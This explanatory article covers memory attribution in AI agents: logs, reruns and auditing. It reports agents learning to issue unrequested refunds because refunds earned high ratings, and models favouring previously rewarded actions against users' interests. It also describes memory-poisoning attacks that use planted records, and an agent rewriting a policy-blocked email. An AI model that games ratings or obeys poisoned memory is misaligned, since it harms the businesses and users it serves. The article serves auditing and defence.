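# Tracing which recalled memories shaped an AI agent's actions

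## What does it mean for a memory to shape an action?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by choosing actions, such as searching a database, sending a message or making a payment, and reading the results. The model keeps nothing between sessions, so many developers give their agents a memory store, an external collection of text records that persists between tasks. When a new task arrives, software picks a few of those records and adds them to the model's input. Memory attribution means trying to establish which of the recalled records changed the agent's actions. This is difficult because the model produces a single action from an input that combines all the recalled records with instructions and the user's request.

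### How a memory reaches an action

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells one such memory system, described in its documentation page *Episodic memory strategy*. The software detects when a task in a conversation has ended and condenses it into a single record, called an episode, with fields for the situation, the user's intent, an assessment and a justification. In the background, a model compares episodes and writes reflections, which are lessons about which tools work for which jobs and which failures recur. At the start of the next task, the agent searches the store for the episodes and reflections most similar to the new case, a step called retrieval. AWS lists customer support among the ideal uses.

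Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, write the agent's choice as a formula. With its symbols spelled out, it reads:

a ~ π(a | instructions, observation, retrieved memories)

Here a is the action, and π is the model's probability distribution over the actions available to it. The sign ~ means that the agent draws its action from that distribution. Everything to the right of the bar is the context, meaning all the text the model receives when it chooses. The formula includes only the retrieved memories, which are a small selection from the store.

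*Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) states explicitly that memory acts only through the retrieved text, while the model's weights (the numbers set during training) stay the same. A record that isn't retrieved can't affect the action directly, but it can affect it indirectly if a model once wrote a reflection based on it and that reflection appears in the context.

The draw matters too. The same context can yield a refund on one run and a shipping update on the next, so "this memory caused the refund" is shorthand for a statement about probabilities. The influence of a memory on an action is the difference that its presence or content makes to the action's probability, other things held equal. For presence, that is:

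influence = π(a | context with the memory) − π(a | same context without it)

The number can be negative, and it belongs to one action in one context.

### The refund

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, describe a customer-service agent that receives a request for an update on a delayed shipment and issues a refund straight away. Behind the refund lies a memory of earlier refunds that scored well. An invented version with a few more parts will be useful. A customer asks a shop's support agent about a parcel that is six days late. The agent refunds the full price, which the customer had not requested. Three memories were in its context:

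- Episode A, the record of a past refund for a late parcel, which earned a high rating.
- Reflection B, "refund delayed customers at once", which a model wrote from episode A and one other episode.
- Policy note C, "refund only after 14 days".

The customer is pleased, no tool has failed, and the system reports no error, but the shop has paid for a parcel that may well arrive tomorrow.

Suppose the model, given this exact context, issues a refund in 80 runs out of 100, and in 95 out of 100 without note C. The influence of C on the refund is then minus 15 percentage points. The note made a refund less likely but did not prevent it, so anyone looking only at the outcome would wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored the policy. Episode A and reflection B are harder to score, because either might be enough to produce the refund without the other.

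Something similar happened in a simulation by Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), described in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They had a service agent handle 100 rounds of requests from a simulated customer and stored the score and feedback from each round in its memory. Every ten rounds, they tested the agent on ten queries. Its rate of inappropriate responses held steady, then jumped at round 60. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. The researchers concluded that it had learned a rule of thumb linking refunds to high ratings.

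They also ran a more controlled version with hand-written memories. It had 40 cases from sales, service, medicine and finance, each with three past successes and three past failures in the context. Leading 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the action that had succeeded before, against the interests of the user or the business, in more than 60% of cases. None of the seven models did so when the context contained no memories.

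The zero is strong evidence that the memories as a block changed what the agents did, but much weaker evidence about any single record. The claim that one refund changed the agent's later behavior rests on timing, and the agent's prompt included past episodes along with how often each type of action had succeeded. In the hand-written service cases, the instructions also defined success as a satisfaction score of 90 or higher. The success rates or the definition of success could have caused much of the change, and comparing all the memory with none of it cannot distinguish between these causes.

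Shao and colleagues also found that adding an instruction to treat the memories as references only and to decide independently lowered the average rate of inappropriate responses from 71.8% to 51.4%. The memories were the same, but their effect was smaller. The influence of episode A can therefore only be defined for a particular combination of instructions, request and other memories.

### Four claims about one memory

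Someone who remarks that episode A "was behind" the refund could mean at least four things, and different evidence settles each.

| Claim about episode A | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| It was in the context when the agent acted (exposure) | A complete record of the model's input |
| The agent mentioned it | The text the agent wrote |
| It changed the probability of the refund (influence) | A comparison of the model's behaviour with and without it |
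| It was a good reason for the refund | A judgement of its content against the facts and the rules |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formalize these distinctions as a set of relations in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on recording and explaining agent runs. A step "uses" a record if the software supplied the record to that step, which an ordinary log can establish. A step "depends on" a record only if it would have gone differently without it. A log covers only the run that happened, so dependence has to be inferred, for instance by rerunning the step without the record. A record "supports" an action if its content, assumed to be true, justifies the action well enough to meet a standard the judges set beforehand. They treat an agent's own citation as only a declaration of support and rank it as the weakest kind of evidence.

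In practice, one of these claims can be true without the others. A step may take in ten records and depend on only one of them. An agent may also cite a passage that did not affect its answer, or act on a memory it never mentions. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) studied systems that answer questions from retrieved documents and cite them. A citation can be correct because the document supports the statement, even if the model produced the statement from prior knowledge and then attached a matching document. They found that for up to 57% of citations, the model had not genuinely relied on the cited source. The study covered document citations rather than agent memories, so the figure does not carry over to the refund example, but it shows that models can often cite sources without relying on them.

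Influence and justification are also separable. A false memory can trigger an action without supporting it, as Wang and colleagues point out, and a sound rule can support an action even if no agent has read it. Under their test for support, reflection B, "refund delayed customers at once", does justify a refund on day six if taken as given. It fails as a good reason only because note C contradicts it and carries more authority. The shop set the policy in note C, whereas a model generalised reflection B from two episodes. A reader can't tell this from the reflection alone and also needs the other records, some knowledge of who wrote them, and a view about which should take precedence.

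The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* draws a related distinction for human action, between normative reasons, which justify an action in the eyes of a well-informed and impartial observer, and motivating reasons, which the person takes to justify it and which guide her in acting. Whether A was a good reason is a question about normative reasons. Influence requires less than motivation. The memory only has to change the action's probability, whether or not the model took it as a reason for anything.

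Before judging whether a memory shaped an action, we also have to decide what counts as "the action". Wang and colleagues distinguish what makes a step happen at all from what shapes its details. Reflection B might explain why the agent gave a refund, while a different memory explains why it refunded the full price instead of half. That second memory has no influence if the action is defined as "a refund", but it may have a great deal if the action is defined as "a full refund".

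### One action and the average over many

A developer who wants to keep the store small has a different question, whether a given record is worth keeping. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, define a memory's utility as the change in expected task performance when the record is in the store compared with when it is not, averaged over the queries the agent might meet. For a single query they split it into two factors:

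utility = probability of retrieval × change in expected performance once the memory is in the context

Utility concerns how well the task turned out, while influence concerns which action the agent chose. Averaging utility across tasks makes the two differ more. For example, a memory might be relevant to only one task in fifty, always be recalled for that task, and raise the chance of success there from 40% to 90%. Its average utility would be 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01, which would put it near the bottom of a ranking by average value despite its large effect when recalled. Reflection B could show the opposite pattern. If most customers who write in have already waited more than 14 days, refunding them at once is usually right, so B earns a good average even though it gives the wrong answer for a parcel six days late.

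Behnam and Wang tested whether such scores apply beyond the queries they came from, using benchmarks that label which memories each question needs. Their method's utility estimates ranked a needed memory above an unneeded one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Estimates made for one specific query reached 78%, but only on that query. No method they tested for combining scores from past queries predicted a memory's value on a new one. Reflection B's good track record is therefore poor evidence about its part in this refund, and what happened in this refund is equally poor evidence for deciding whether to delete B.

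A high average also doesn't make a memory a good reason, since the measure of success may be flawed. *TAME* (2026), a paper on agents that revise their memories as they work, describes stored strategies that raise the task reward but are brittle, unsafe or otherwise untrustworthy. If an agent updates its store by task success alone, such strategies can accumulate and then be retrieved more often. Episode A fits this description, and a success-driven system would keep it because of its high rating.

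### Who needs to know

A developer repairing the support agent wants to know which record influenced the refunds so that she can change it. A rough answer is enough, because she can alter the store, run the agent again and see whether the refunds stop. But deleting episode A would leave reflection B in place, since Luo and colleagues describe a stored reflection as an independent entry. She may also never find the fault. AWS sensibly suggests that developers look through reflections and unsuccessful episodes for problems that a change to the agent's code could solve, but the store would list this refund as a success.

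An investigator is more constrained. Suppose the shop has lost a large sum to early refunds and wants to know whether the fault lies with the company that supplied the memory software, the employee who approved reflection B, or the model. The investigator must explain particular past actions, often from records kept by one of the interested parties. Holding a component responsible means claiming that things would have gone differently without it, and Wang and colleagues stress that a log never contains what would have happened. Without a rerun, the investigator can reconstruct the order of events but cannot establish what caused the refunds.

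Finally, the overseer checks whether acceptable results came from acceptable reasons. Existing methods for diagnosing agents mostly start from a visible failure and work back to the faulty step, so, as Qian and colleagues argue, they can't be used when no error occurs. Memory's influence is often what the designers wanted. In one of Qian and colleagues' test cases, a fitness-coach agent set up to favour heavy lifting recalls a user's knee injury and recommends gentle exercises. The overseer has to distinguish cases like this from the refund, and sometimes the outcome doesn't help. If the parcel had been twenty days late, the same reflection could have led the agent to issue the same refund, which would have complied with the policy. The fault would then have stayed hidden until a customer wrote in on day six.

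## What does a retrieval log show?

A developer or investigator looking into the early refund will usually start with the retrieval log, which records which memories the software retrieved, when, for what query and with what result. A complete log shows what text the model received, but not which part of that text changed the action. Many real logs lack the detail to show even what the model received.

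### What the log has to hold

A log entry for the refund could look like the invented one below. It adds a fourth memory, episode D, in which a parcel was late and the agent only sent a tracking link.

```
task         4471, step 3
query        "customer asking about parcel, six days late"
store        support-memory, version 212
candidates   B  reflection    0.91   inserted, position 1
             A  episode       0.88   inserted, position 2
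             C  policy note   0.74   inserted, position 3
             D  episode       0.71   left out
context      full text saved as ctx-4471-3
model        support-model, version 2026-10-01
sampling     temperature 0.7, seed 100
action       issue_refund(order 4471, amount: full)
```

The decimals are similarity scores, which the search computes by comparing each record with the query. The temperature controls how much the model's choices vary from run to run, and the seed is the starting number for the random draw.

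| Missing field | What is lost |
|---|---|
| Query | Whether the wording of the search made it miss a memory. Software often searches with its own rewording of the customer's message. |
| Store version | What the store held at the time. Today's store may contain a new episode about this very refund. |
| Candidates and scores | The difference between a memory that ranked too low and one that was never in the store. |
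| Exact text and position | What the model received. Software may shorten or reformat a record, and the order of passages can affect the model's response. |
| Model version | The chance to rerun the step on the same model. |
| Sampling settings | The chance to rerun it with the same randomness. |
| Action with its details | Whether the agent refunded the full price or half of it. |

The log should store each record's text, not just its identifier. If a background process rewrote reflection B after it was retrieved, the identifier now leads to wording that the model never received. The log should also include the rest of the context, because other text, such as the added instruction in Shao and colleagues' tests, can change a memory's effect.

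A log can also record the right events with too little detail to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that calls a database and a log that notes the call but omits the arguments and the data returned. The paper treats these as two separate measurements: whether an action appears in the record, and whether enough fields survive to reconstruct it. The log in this example passes only the first.

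### Memories that never reached the context

A log is most reliable for ruling out a memory's direct influence. If the log is complete and a memory is absent from the context at a given step, the memory did not directly influence that step. It may still have had an indirect influence, through a reflection or through an earlier plan that the agent is still following. But if note C had been missing when the agent issued the refund, the developer would need to repair the search, not ask why the agent disregarded the policy.

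This kind of absence can be hard to notice from outside, because an agent may still recall a fact when someone asks for it. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, July 2026) presents a benchmark that measures the problem. Each of its 125 tasks pairs a personal fact with a later request whose right answer depends on it. For example, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but neither message mentions almonds, so a search that compares the two texts finds little in common.

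The researchers placed each fact in the middle of a long simulated history and tested the memory system 38 sessions later, once with a direct question about the fact and once with the indirect request. For the indirect request, they judged separately whether the context contained the fact and whether the answer took proper account of it. The table gives some of the results, in percent. A-Mem, A-RAG and MemoryOS are three of the six memory systems in the study.

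| System | Recalled on a direct question | In the context for the indirect request | Applied in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 100.0 | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| A-RAG | 93.6 | 11.2 | 7.2 |
| MemoryOS | 96.8 | 7.2 | 14.4 |
| Plain similarity search | 97.6 | 6.4 | 16.0 |
| Fact placed in the context by hand | – | 100.0 | 84.0 |

The 12% for A-Mem was the highest share any system reached. GPT-5-mini produced the answers in every row, and it applied the fact in 84% of tasks when the fact was in its context. Most of the failures therefore arose before the model could use the memory. These four rows come from runs with a larger embedding, the list of numbers that represents a text's meaning in a similarity search. With a smaller one, A-Mem brought the fact into the context in only 2.4% of tasks. Li and colleagues also tried a simple alternative, keeping a profile of the user in the context at all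 times, and the share of tasks in which the model applied the fact rose to 68.8%.

These rates overstate how often an ordinary agent misses what it needs. The researchers discarded 700 of 1,000 candidate tasks because the fact and the request looked too much alike, which is when retrieval works. Their result still shows that good direct recall is no evidence that a memory will be in the context when the agent needs it.

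The last two columns show that plain similarity search brought the fact into the context in 8 of the 125 tasks, yet 20 answers took account of it. At least 12 answers therefore fitted the user's fact although it was not in the context, perhaps because a careful general answer about macarons mentions nuts anyway. Someone reading only those answers could easily credit the memory, and could correct that mistake by checking a log. A-RAG delivered the fact in 14 tasks but only 9 answers applied it, so at least 5 answers failed to take account of a fact that was in the context.

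### Recall followed by action

A retrieval log shows little about what happens after a memory enters the context. In the refund entry, B and C both appear as inserted text with a score and a position, and nothing in the log shows that note C made the refund less likely. The scores don't show this either, because they measure how closely a record resembles the query. Episode A scores well because it is about a late parcel, and it would score just as well if it had no effect on the model's output.

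If a log shows that an agent recalled a record and then acted in line with it, the record may have led to the action. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) tested the limits of this kind of inference in a security setting, where an attacker has planted a harmful record in an agent's memory. The detector searched the log of the agent's tool calls for a read from memory followed by an outgoing message. An agent that needs the planted record to carry out the attack has to produce that pattern.

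Harmless agents also read from memory before sending a message, for example when they look up a colleague's address and then write to the colleague. In a preregistered experiment (one whose analysis the researcher fixed in advance) with 13 models and 4,160 trials, the detector raised false alarms on between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless runs. It flagged every harmless run in which the agent read from memory before sending. If one run in a hundred involved an attack, fewer than 4 in 100 alarms would be genuine. An earlier version of the paper recommended the read-then-send pattern as a first filter, but the revised version withdraws that recommendation.

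Across models, Leong found almost no correlation (0.031) between how often an attack succeeded and how often the pattern appeared. Some models showed the pattern in every run but never carried out the attack. They had read the planted record and did not follow its instructions. The pattern is thus good evidence that a model accessed its memory, but very poor evidence that it obeyed what it read there.

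The absence of the pattern can also mislead. Some agents search their memory by calling a tool, and the call appears in the log. For others, the surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the context before the model starts. A log of the agent's tool calls then contains no retrieval, even though the memory is in the context. In one comparison on a single model, the detector flagged all 39 successful attacks when the agent had to call a tool, and none of the 57 when the software inserted the record. The negative conclusion in the previous section therefore requires a log of everything that entered the context.

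Leong also ran into a problem with searches that come back empty. Agents that already had the planted content in their context seemed to retrieve it from memory less often, and an earlier draft attributed this to a choice not to search. A follow-up kept the context the same and varied only the contents of the store. The agent consulted memory in every session, and it returned the content from memory in 108 of 108 trials when the store held it and in none of 108 when it did not. A log that keeps only successful retrievals would make the agents whose store lacked the content look as if they had never searched.

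Statistical methods can extract more information from a large collection of logs than from a single entry, particularly when the same memory appears in some entries but not others, which allows comparison between them.

### Why record during the run

If developers turn on detailed logging only after an incident, they have to explain the refund from whatever the software was already recording. Nian and colleagues argue for run-time recording for this reason. A reviewer can inspect code and settings before deployment but can't see what the agent will actually do, and an investigator can gather surviving evidence afterwards but can't recreate what nobody captured. Software can both observe an action and make a protected record of it only during the run.

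The paper lists five things an auditor needs to know to reach a defensible verdict: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. A policy check can come out as compliant, as a violation or as undecidable. The paper proves that if a field the policy depends on is missing from every relevant step, the answer is undecidable, however many other events the log contains. Suppose the shop's rule is that no agent may refund before day 14 without a manager's approval. If the log has no approval field, the auditor can't tell from it whether the day-six refund broke the rule.

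Context has to include what the agent tried and abandoned. In one example, an agent looks up some records and then emails a customer, and the log shows both steps. The log omits that a policy check blocked the first version of the email, that the agent rewrote it, and that a person approved the new version. Without those events, an auditor can't tell a clean run from an attempt to get around the policy.

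Trustworthiness matters most to the investigator whose records come from an interested party. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels:

- no protection, so that anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed;
- append-only storage, which prevents deletion and reordering;
- hash chaining, in which each entry carries a digital fingerprint that depends on the one before, so that a change to one entry breaks the links after it;
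- digital signatures, which let an outsider check the log without relying on the system that produced it.

Few agent systems get above the lowest level of this scale. One review found only two approaches that offered tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records, and Wang and colleagues likewise found little reporting of such protection in their survey.

Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per action for software that checks each action before it runs and writes a tamper-evident record, which is negligible next to the time a language model takes to respond. Privacy is a more serious obstacle to logging than delay, since a full record of the context is also a full record of what customers wrote. They treat privacy as a constraint on how an organization collects and keeps evidence. That is fair, but applying that constraint can easily remove the inserted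 text that an attribution depends on.

The paper also describes experiments on recovering information after conventional logs had gone missing, which restored part of what an auditor needs to assign responsibility. But even a signed entry proves only that reflection B was in the context and that nobody has altered the entry since.

### What current tools record and display

Most of the fields in the refund entry already have standard names. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for recording what software does. Its *Gen AI* page lists fields for the search query, the identifier and score of each retrieved document, the instructions, the messages sent to the model in their original order, the temperature, the seed and the arguments of each tool call. It lists separate fields for the model the developer requested and the model that responded, because a general name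 such as "gpt-4" can stand for a specific dated version. According to the page, using the same seed makes the same result more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

The standard defines specific operations for memory. *Memory*, from the documentation of Latitude, a company that sells tracing software, lists them as creating, updating, deleting and searching records, with fields for the store, record, query and content. Latitude saves a record's full text at each write and orders the versions by time, so a developer could look up the text of reflection B at the time of the refund. This works only if the agent reports every write and includes the text. If the text is left out, Latitude shows that the record changed and marks the content as not captured.

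In practice, the text is the part most likely to be missing. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the software vendor TrueFoundry, explains that recording prompts and outputs is opt-in because they often contain personal or business data. The conventions were still in development in August 2026, with no official release. The software around the agent also has to produce the records. A gateway, a program that relays an agent's calls to the model, can record the traffic that passes through it but not a memory search that runs inside the application. Its log could include the inserted text as part of the model's input but omit the candidates and their scores.

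Ordinary users see much less. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (May 5, 2026) announced "memory sources" for ChatGPT, a list of saved memories, past chats and other items that appears with a personalized reply. OpenAI warned that the list may leave out factors that shaped the answer, and may show some of the most relevant past chats rather than every chat that ChatGPT searched and referenced. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says the items "contributed to personalization" but doesn't explain how the software decides this. The list is therefore a partial record of what the model saw, with the items labeled as causes of the reply. ChatGPT's memory also now depends heavily on a background process, described in OpenAI's *Dreaming*, that combines many conversations. Users review the result as a summary, which the help page says can omit details that ChatGPT may still use.

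Anthropic's assistant, Claude, shows searches of past chats as tool calls in the conversation and links to the earlier conversations it references, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Users can also read and edit each topic that Claude has saved. For organizations, though, the audit log records when an owner turns memory on or off but not the edits that individual members make. An administrator who exports the current contents of memory might therefore still be unable to establish what it held on the day of a disputed answer. Google promises only that its assistant, Gemini, will try to reference or explain the information it used from connected sources, and such an explanation is only the model's own account.

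### Logging duties in the European Union

*Article 12* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act will require high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The requirement applies from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. A shop's refund agent would probably fall outside both groups.

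The article defines the logs mainly by their purpose. According to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, they must capture events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring after the system goes on the market, and to monitoring by the organizations that use it. Those organizations must keep the logs for at least six months, according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide. The guide also lists minimum contents, including the period of each use and the database searched, but the Act requires these only for remote biometric identification. For other high-risk systems, the stated purposes don't mention memory. A provider could argue that logging inputs, outputs and errors is enough, and a regulator could reply that nobody can trace a risk to a bad reflection without a copy of it.

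*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, supports the regulator's position in a similar dispute. It argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions do not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI systems share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight. At the shop, an employee approved reflection B before any agent used it. The retrieval log would include the reflection's text and score but not the approval.

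## What happens when a memory is removed and the decision is rerun?

A complete retrieval log can show that episode A, reflection B and policy note C were all in the context when the support agent issued its early refund. To find out how much one of them contributed, a developer can delete it from the saved context and have the model choose again. This leave-one-out test is the most direct way to measure a memory's influence, because it estimates the two probabilities that define influence: the probability of the action with the memory and the probability without it.

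### The procedure

For episode A, the developer would:

1. load the saved text of the context, with the same model version and sampling settings as on the day of the refund;
2. run the model many times on the unchanged text and count the refunds;
3. delete episode A and leave everything else as it was;
4. run the model equally often on the edited text and count again;
5. subtract one share from the other and calculate the margin of error.

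She then puts A back and repeats steps 3 to 5 for B and C. The context stays frozen throughout, which means that the software doesn't search the store again, rewrite any record or fetch new information about the parcel. Suppose the true probabilities are these (the numbers are invented):

| Context | Probability of a refund | Influence of the missing memory |
|---|---|---|
| All three memories | 0.80 | – |
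| Without episode A | 0.78 | +2 points |
| Without reflection B | 0.76 | +4 points |
| Without note C | 0.95 | −15 points |

Notes A and B each seem to matter little compared with note C. But when one of them is removed, the agent could be relying on the other instead, in which case these figures would understate the influence of both.

Step 2 is needed because the refund in the log, made with all three memories in place, is a single draw from a distribution. Treating it as a 100% refund rate and comparing it with the 78% without A would suggest that A has an influence of 22 points, but 20 of those points would appear after deleting any record, even one with no effect.

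Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, proves that redrawing a whole step of an agent's run and letting all later steps choose afresh can fail to show whether that step mattered. In a constructed chain of four steps, one step retrieves the information that decides the outcome, and another has no connection to the outcome. Redrawing either step in this way moves the expected result away from the recorded one by exactly the same amount on every run, so no threshold on the size of the effect can separate the two.

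A rerun needs a control that goes through the same restart procedure. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a protocol for diagnosing failed agent runs, tests a corrected action by restarting the agent at that point five times. It also restarts the agent five times with its original action, then subtracts that success rate from the rate with the correction. This removes from the result the agent's chance of recovering without help and any effect of the restart itself.

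### How many reruns the test needs

The number of runs depends mostly on the size of the effect. For two conditions with refund probabilities p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation for the runs needed in each condition is:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 is based on the conventional significance level of 5% and power of 80%. The test then has a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size.

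| Change in refund probability | Runs per condition |
|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.60 | about 80 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 (without C) | about 75 |
| 0.80 to 0.76 (without B) | about 1,700 |
| 0.80 to 0.78 (without A) | about 6,500 |

Halving the size of the effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. A developer can therefore establish note C's influence in an afternoon, but might never do enough runs to test episode A properly. If she made only 100 runs per condition and observed 80 and 78 refunds, the 95% interval for A's influence would be about −9 to +13 percentage points.

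Published experiments often use far fewer runs. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a procedure that replays each decision in an agent's run with alternative actions and compares the outcomes. The difference in outcomes was exactly zero for 69.5% of the decisions. In 1,184 of these, every replay in both conditions had failed, and the data ruled out only changes in probability larger than 63 percentage points. An outcome with a 63% chance of occurring will still fail to occur three times in a row about 5% of the time. The paper therefore treats each zero as the limit of what the replays could detect, not as proof of no effect.

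A developer who controls the model's random draws needs far fewer runs, because she can use the same draws with and without A. If each decision is treated as a random number between 0 and 1, with a refund whenever the number falls below the refund probability, the two contexts lead to different actions only when the number lands between 0.78 and 0.80. Every such difference is in the same direction, and six are enough for significance at the 5% level. About 400 pairs of runs would produce six differences with 80% probability, compared with 6,500 runs per condition for independent draws.

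Real agents fall short of this ideal because a model writes an action as a series of tokens (short pieces of text), with a random draw for each. Once two texts diverge, the same draws no longer correspond to the same choices. Mahale found that agreement between paired runs collapsed when the sampler sorted its vocabulary by probability.

Using the same random draws in both runs can also hide a real effect. In Mahale's chain, the retrieved value affects the outcome directly and through a later tool call, which usually copies the value but reverses it one time in ten. When the call reverses the value, the two effects cancel and the test returns exactly zero for the decisive step. The effect reappears when the test covers many different draws, so a zero from a single recorded run is not evidence that a memory had no effect.

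### Choices that change the result

Deleting a record also changes the context around it. In the refund log, A sat between B and C, so deleting it shortens the context and moves the policy note up. Mahale redraws a step's action instead of deleting the step, arguing that a run with a missing step is unlike anything the system would normally encounter. This objection is weaker for memories, because the number of relevant records varies from task to task and the support agent could easily have received a context with only B and C. Replacing the record with neutral text of the same length would keep the other records in position, but the neutral text may itself affect the decision.

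The developer must also decide whether to repeat the search. If she deletes A from the store and lets the software retrieve again, episode D, the one with the tracking link, takes A's place. Suppose the refund probability then drops by 15 points to 0.65. Only 2 of those points reflect A's influence on the original decision, and the other 13 come from adding D. She needs the frozen context to explain the past refund, but the repeated search to find out what deleting A would do in practice. *ReplayLens* (2026) starts from an earlier stage. Its audit edits the logged history, rebuilds the memory with the same writing procedure and compares the agent's actions, so it would also pick up the change in a reflection such as B that a model had written from A.

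Instead of counting refunds across thousands of samples, software can compute the probability that the model gives to the recorded action. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and adding the logarithms of the probabilities for the action's tokens gives the action's log-probability. This takes only one pass over each context, but the result can differ from a count of refunds.

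A change in log probability can misrepresent a memory's effect for two reasons. First, logarithms measure ratios. A fall from 0.80 to 0.40 and a fall from 0.002 to 0.001 both count as a loss of 0.69, although the first changes 40 decisions in 100 and the second changes 1 in 1,000. Second, many agents write out their reasoning before they act. If the scored text includes a line such as "earlier refunds for late parcels earned high ratings, so I will refund", the refund is almost certain with or without episode A, because A's effect has already passed into the reasoning. Sampling new reasoning together with new actions avoids this second problem.

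The developer's measure also has to match her definition of the action. If the model switches to a half refund, the log-probability of `issue_refund(order 4471, amount: full)` falls, but a count of all refunds stays the same. If the scored text also includes the message to the customer, a change in the wording of the apology will look like a change in the decision.

*Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) reports that removing or replacing the stored history of robot control systems could change the numbers describing a movement while the robot still took the same branch of the task. This counts as influence if the tester compares the raw numbers, but not if the tester compares branches. It is best to define influence before the reruns, since otherwise the tester can pick whichever definition gives the most striking effect.

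### Restoring the original conditions

For a single decision, the frozen context contains everything the model received, and no outside system has to respond. Some tests let the agent finish the task after the change, for instance to see whether it later reverses the refund. For these tests, the tester has to restore files, databases and tools to their state at the time of the decision and show that the restoration worked.

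In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) propose a reporting standard for anyone who attributes an agent's behavior to something in its history. Researchers should save a state from which the agent can continue, change only the history it sees, and run it from there. They should also report a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found several methods that already rerun agents from saved points, but none that reported such a rate.

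In their own experiment, they replaced the language model with a fixed script, so that the only randomness came from tools that failed in 5% or 20% of calls. They saved 24 states and restored each one into five copies, which matched the saved data exactly. The five copies of each state behaved identically, but they departed from the live run in 9 states at the 5% failure rate and in 20 states at the 20% rate.

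The saved data had omitted the position in the stream of random numbers that determined which calls failed. When the researchers saved and restored that position too, every copy matched the live run. Comparing the copies with each other would never have revealed the fault. Checking the final results would not have revealed it either, because the script retried failed calls and completed the task either way. The experiment doesn't show how much such a fault would change a real model's choices.

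Pakhomov and Nijkamp also sent identical requests with identical seeds to a model hosted by an outside company. None of the four pairs of calls they could compare produced the same text, while a serving setup under their own control reproduced all 34 calls. Four pairs is a very small sample, but a known mechanism could explain the mismatches. Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay* that hosted models can vary even at temperature zero, because rounding depends on the order of the calculations and on how many requests the hardware processes together. Shah's software therefore runs the agent forward several times after each change and reports a confidence interval for the effect. Users of hosted models can usually compare distributions of actions but can't count on an exact replay.

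### Qian and colleagues' two-stage method

An agent's history may contain hundreds of sentences, and testing each of them in the full context would be expensive. Qian and colleagues, who described the delayed-parcel refund, reduce the work by finding the important steps first and then testing only the sentences inside them. They split the history into components C₁, C₂ and so on, each of which is one message, thought, tool result or memory retrieval. Their software reveals these to the model one at a time, in the order in which they occurred, and after each one it scores the action a that the agent eventually took:

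ψᵢ = log π(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ)

gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁

The gain gᵢ is the rise in the action's log-probability when component i appears. Components with a large gain go on to the second stage, in which each sentence s receives two scores:

drop(s) = log π(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log π(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ without s)

hold(s) = log π(a | s alone) − log π(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ)

Drop is a leave-one-out test that measures whether a sentence was necessary for the action. Hold measures whether the sentence alone is enough to produce the action. The method ranks sentences by the sum of the two scores.

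In that sum, the term for the complete text appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels:

drop(s) + hold(s) = log π(a | s alone) − log π(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ without s)

The final score compares a sentence by itself with everything except that sentence. If a sentence has a strong effect on its own, the score can rank it highly even if deleting it would have made almost no difference. This helps find evidence that other text duplicates, but it doesn't measure influence as defined here. The history in these formulas also stops at component i, but the agent acted after reading everything that followed.

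Another weakness of the gain is that it depends on the order in which the records are revealed. In the refund example, suppose note C has already been revealed. If A comes before B, then B's gain is log(0.80/0.76), or about 0.05. If B comes before A, then A's gain is log(0.80/0.78), or about 0.03. Whichever record comes last accounts for almost none of the increase, and the earlier one accounts for the rest. The historical order is a reasonable choice for steps that happened one after another, but A, B and C entered the context together, and their order in it reflects only their similarity scores.

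To test the method, Qian and colleagues constructed eight trajectories (complete records of agent runs) with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model whose weights anyone can download. Memory drives the action in three of them and tools in five. In one memory case, the agent is a family financial assistant told to be extremely frugal. The user says they ignored its advice and bought an expensive gaming laptop, which then helped to earn $800. Later the user asks about a $1,000 ergonomic chair, and the agent recommends buying it. The component with the largest gain was the user's report about the laptop, and the top sentence in it was the one about the $800.

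The agent plausibly generalized too far from a single success. A direct check would be to delete the sentence about the $800, sample new recommendations and count how often the agent still favors the chair.

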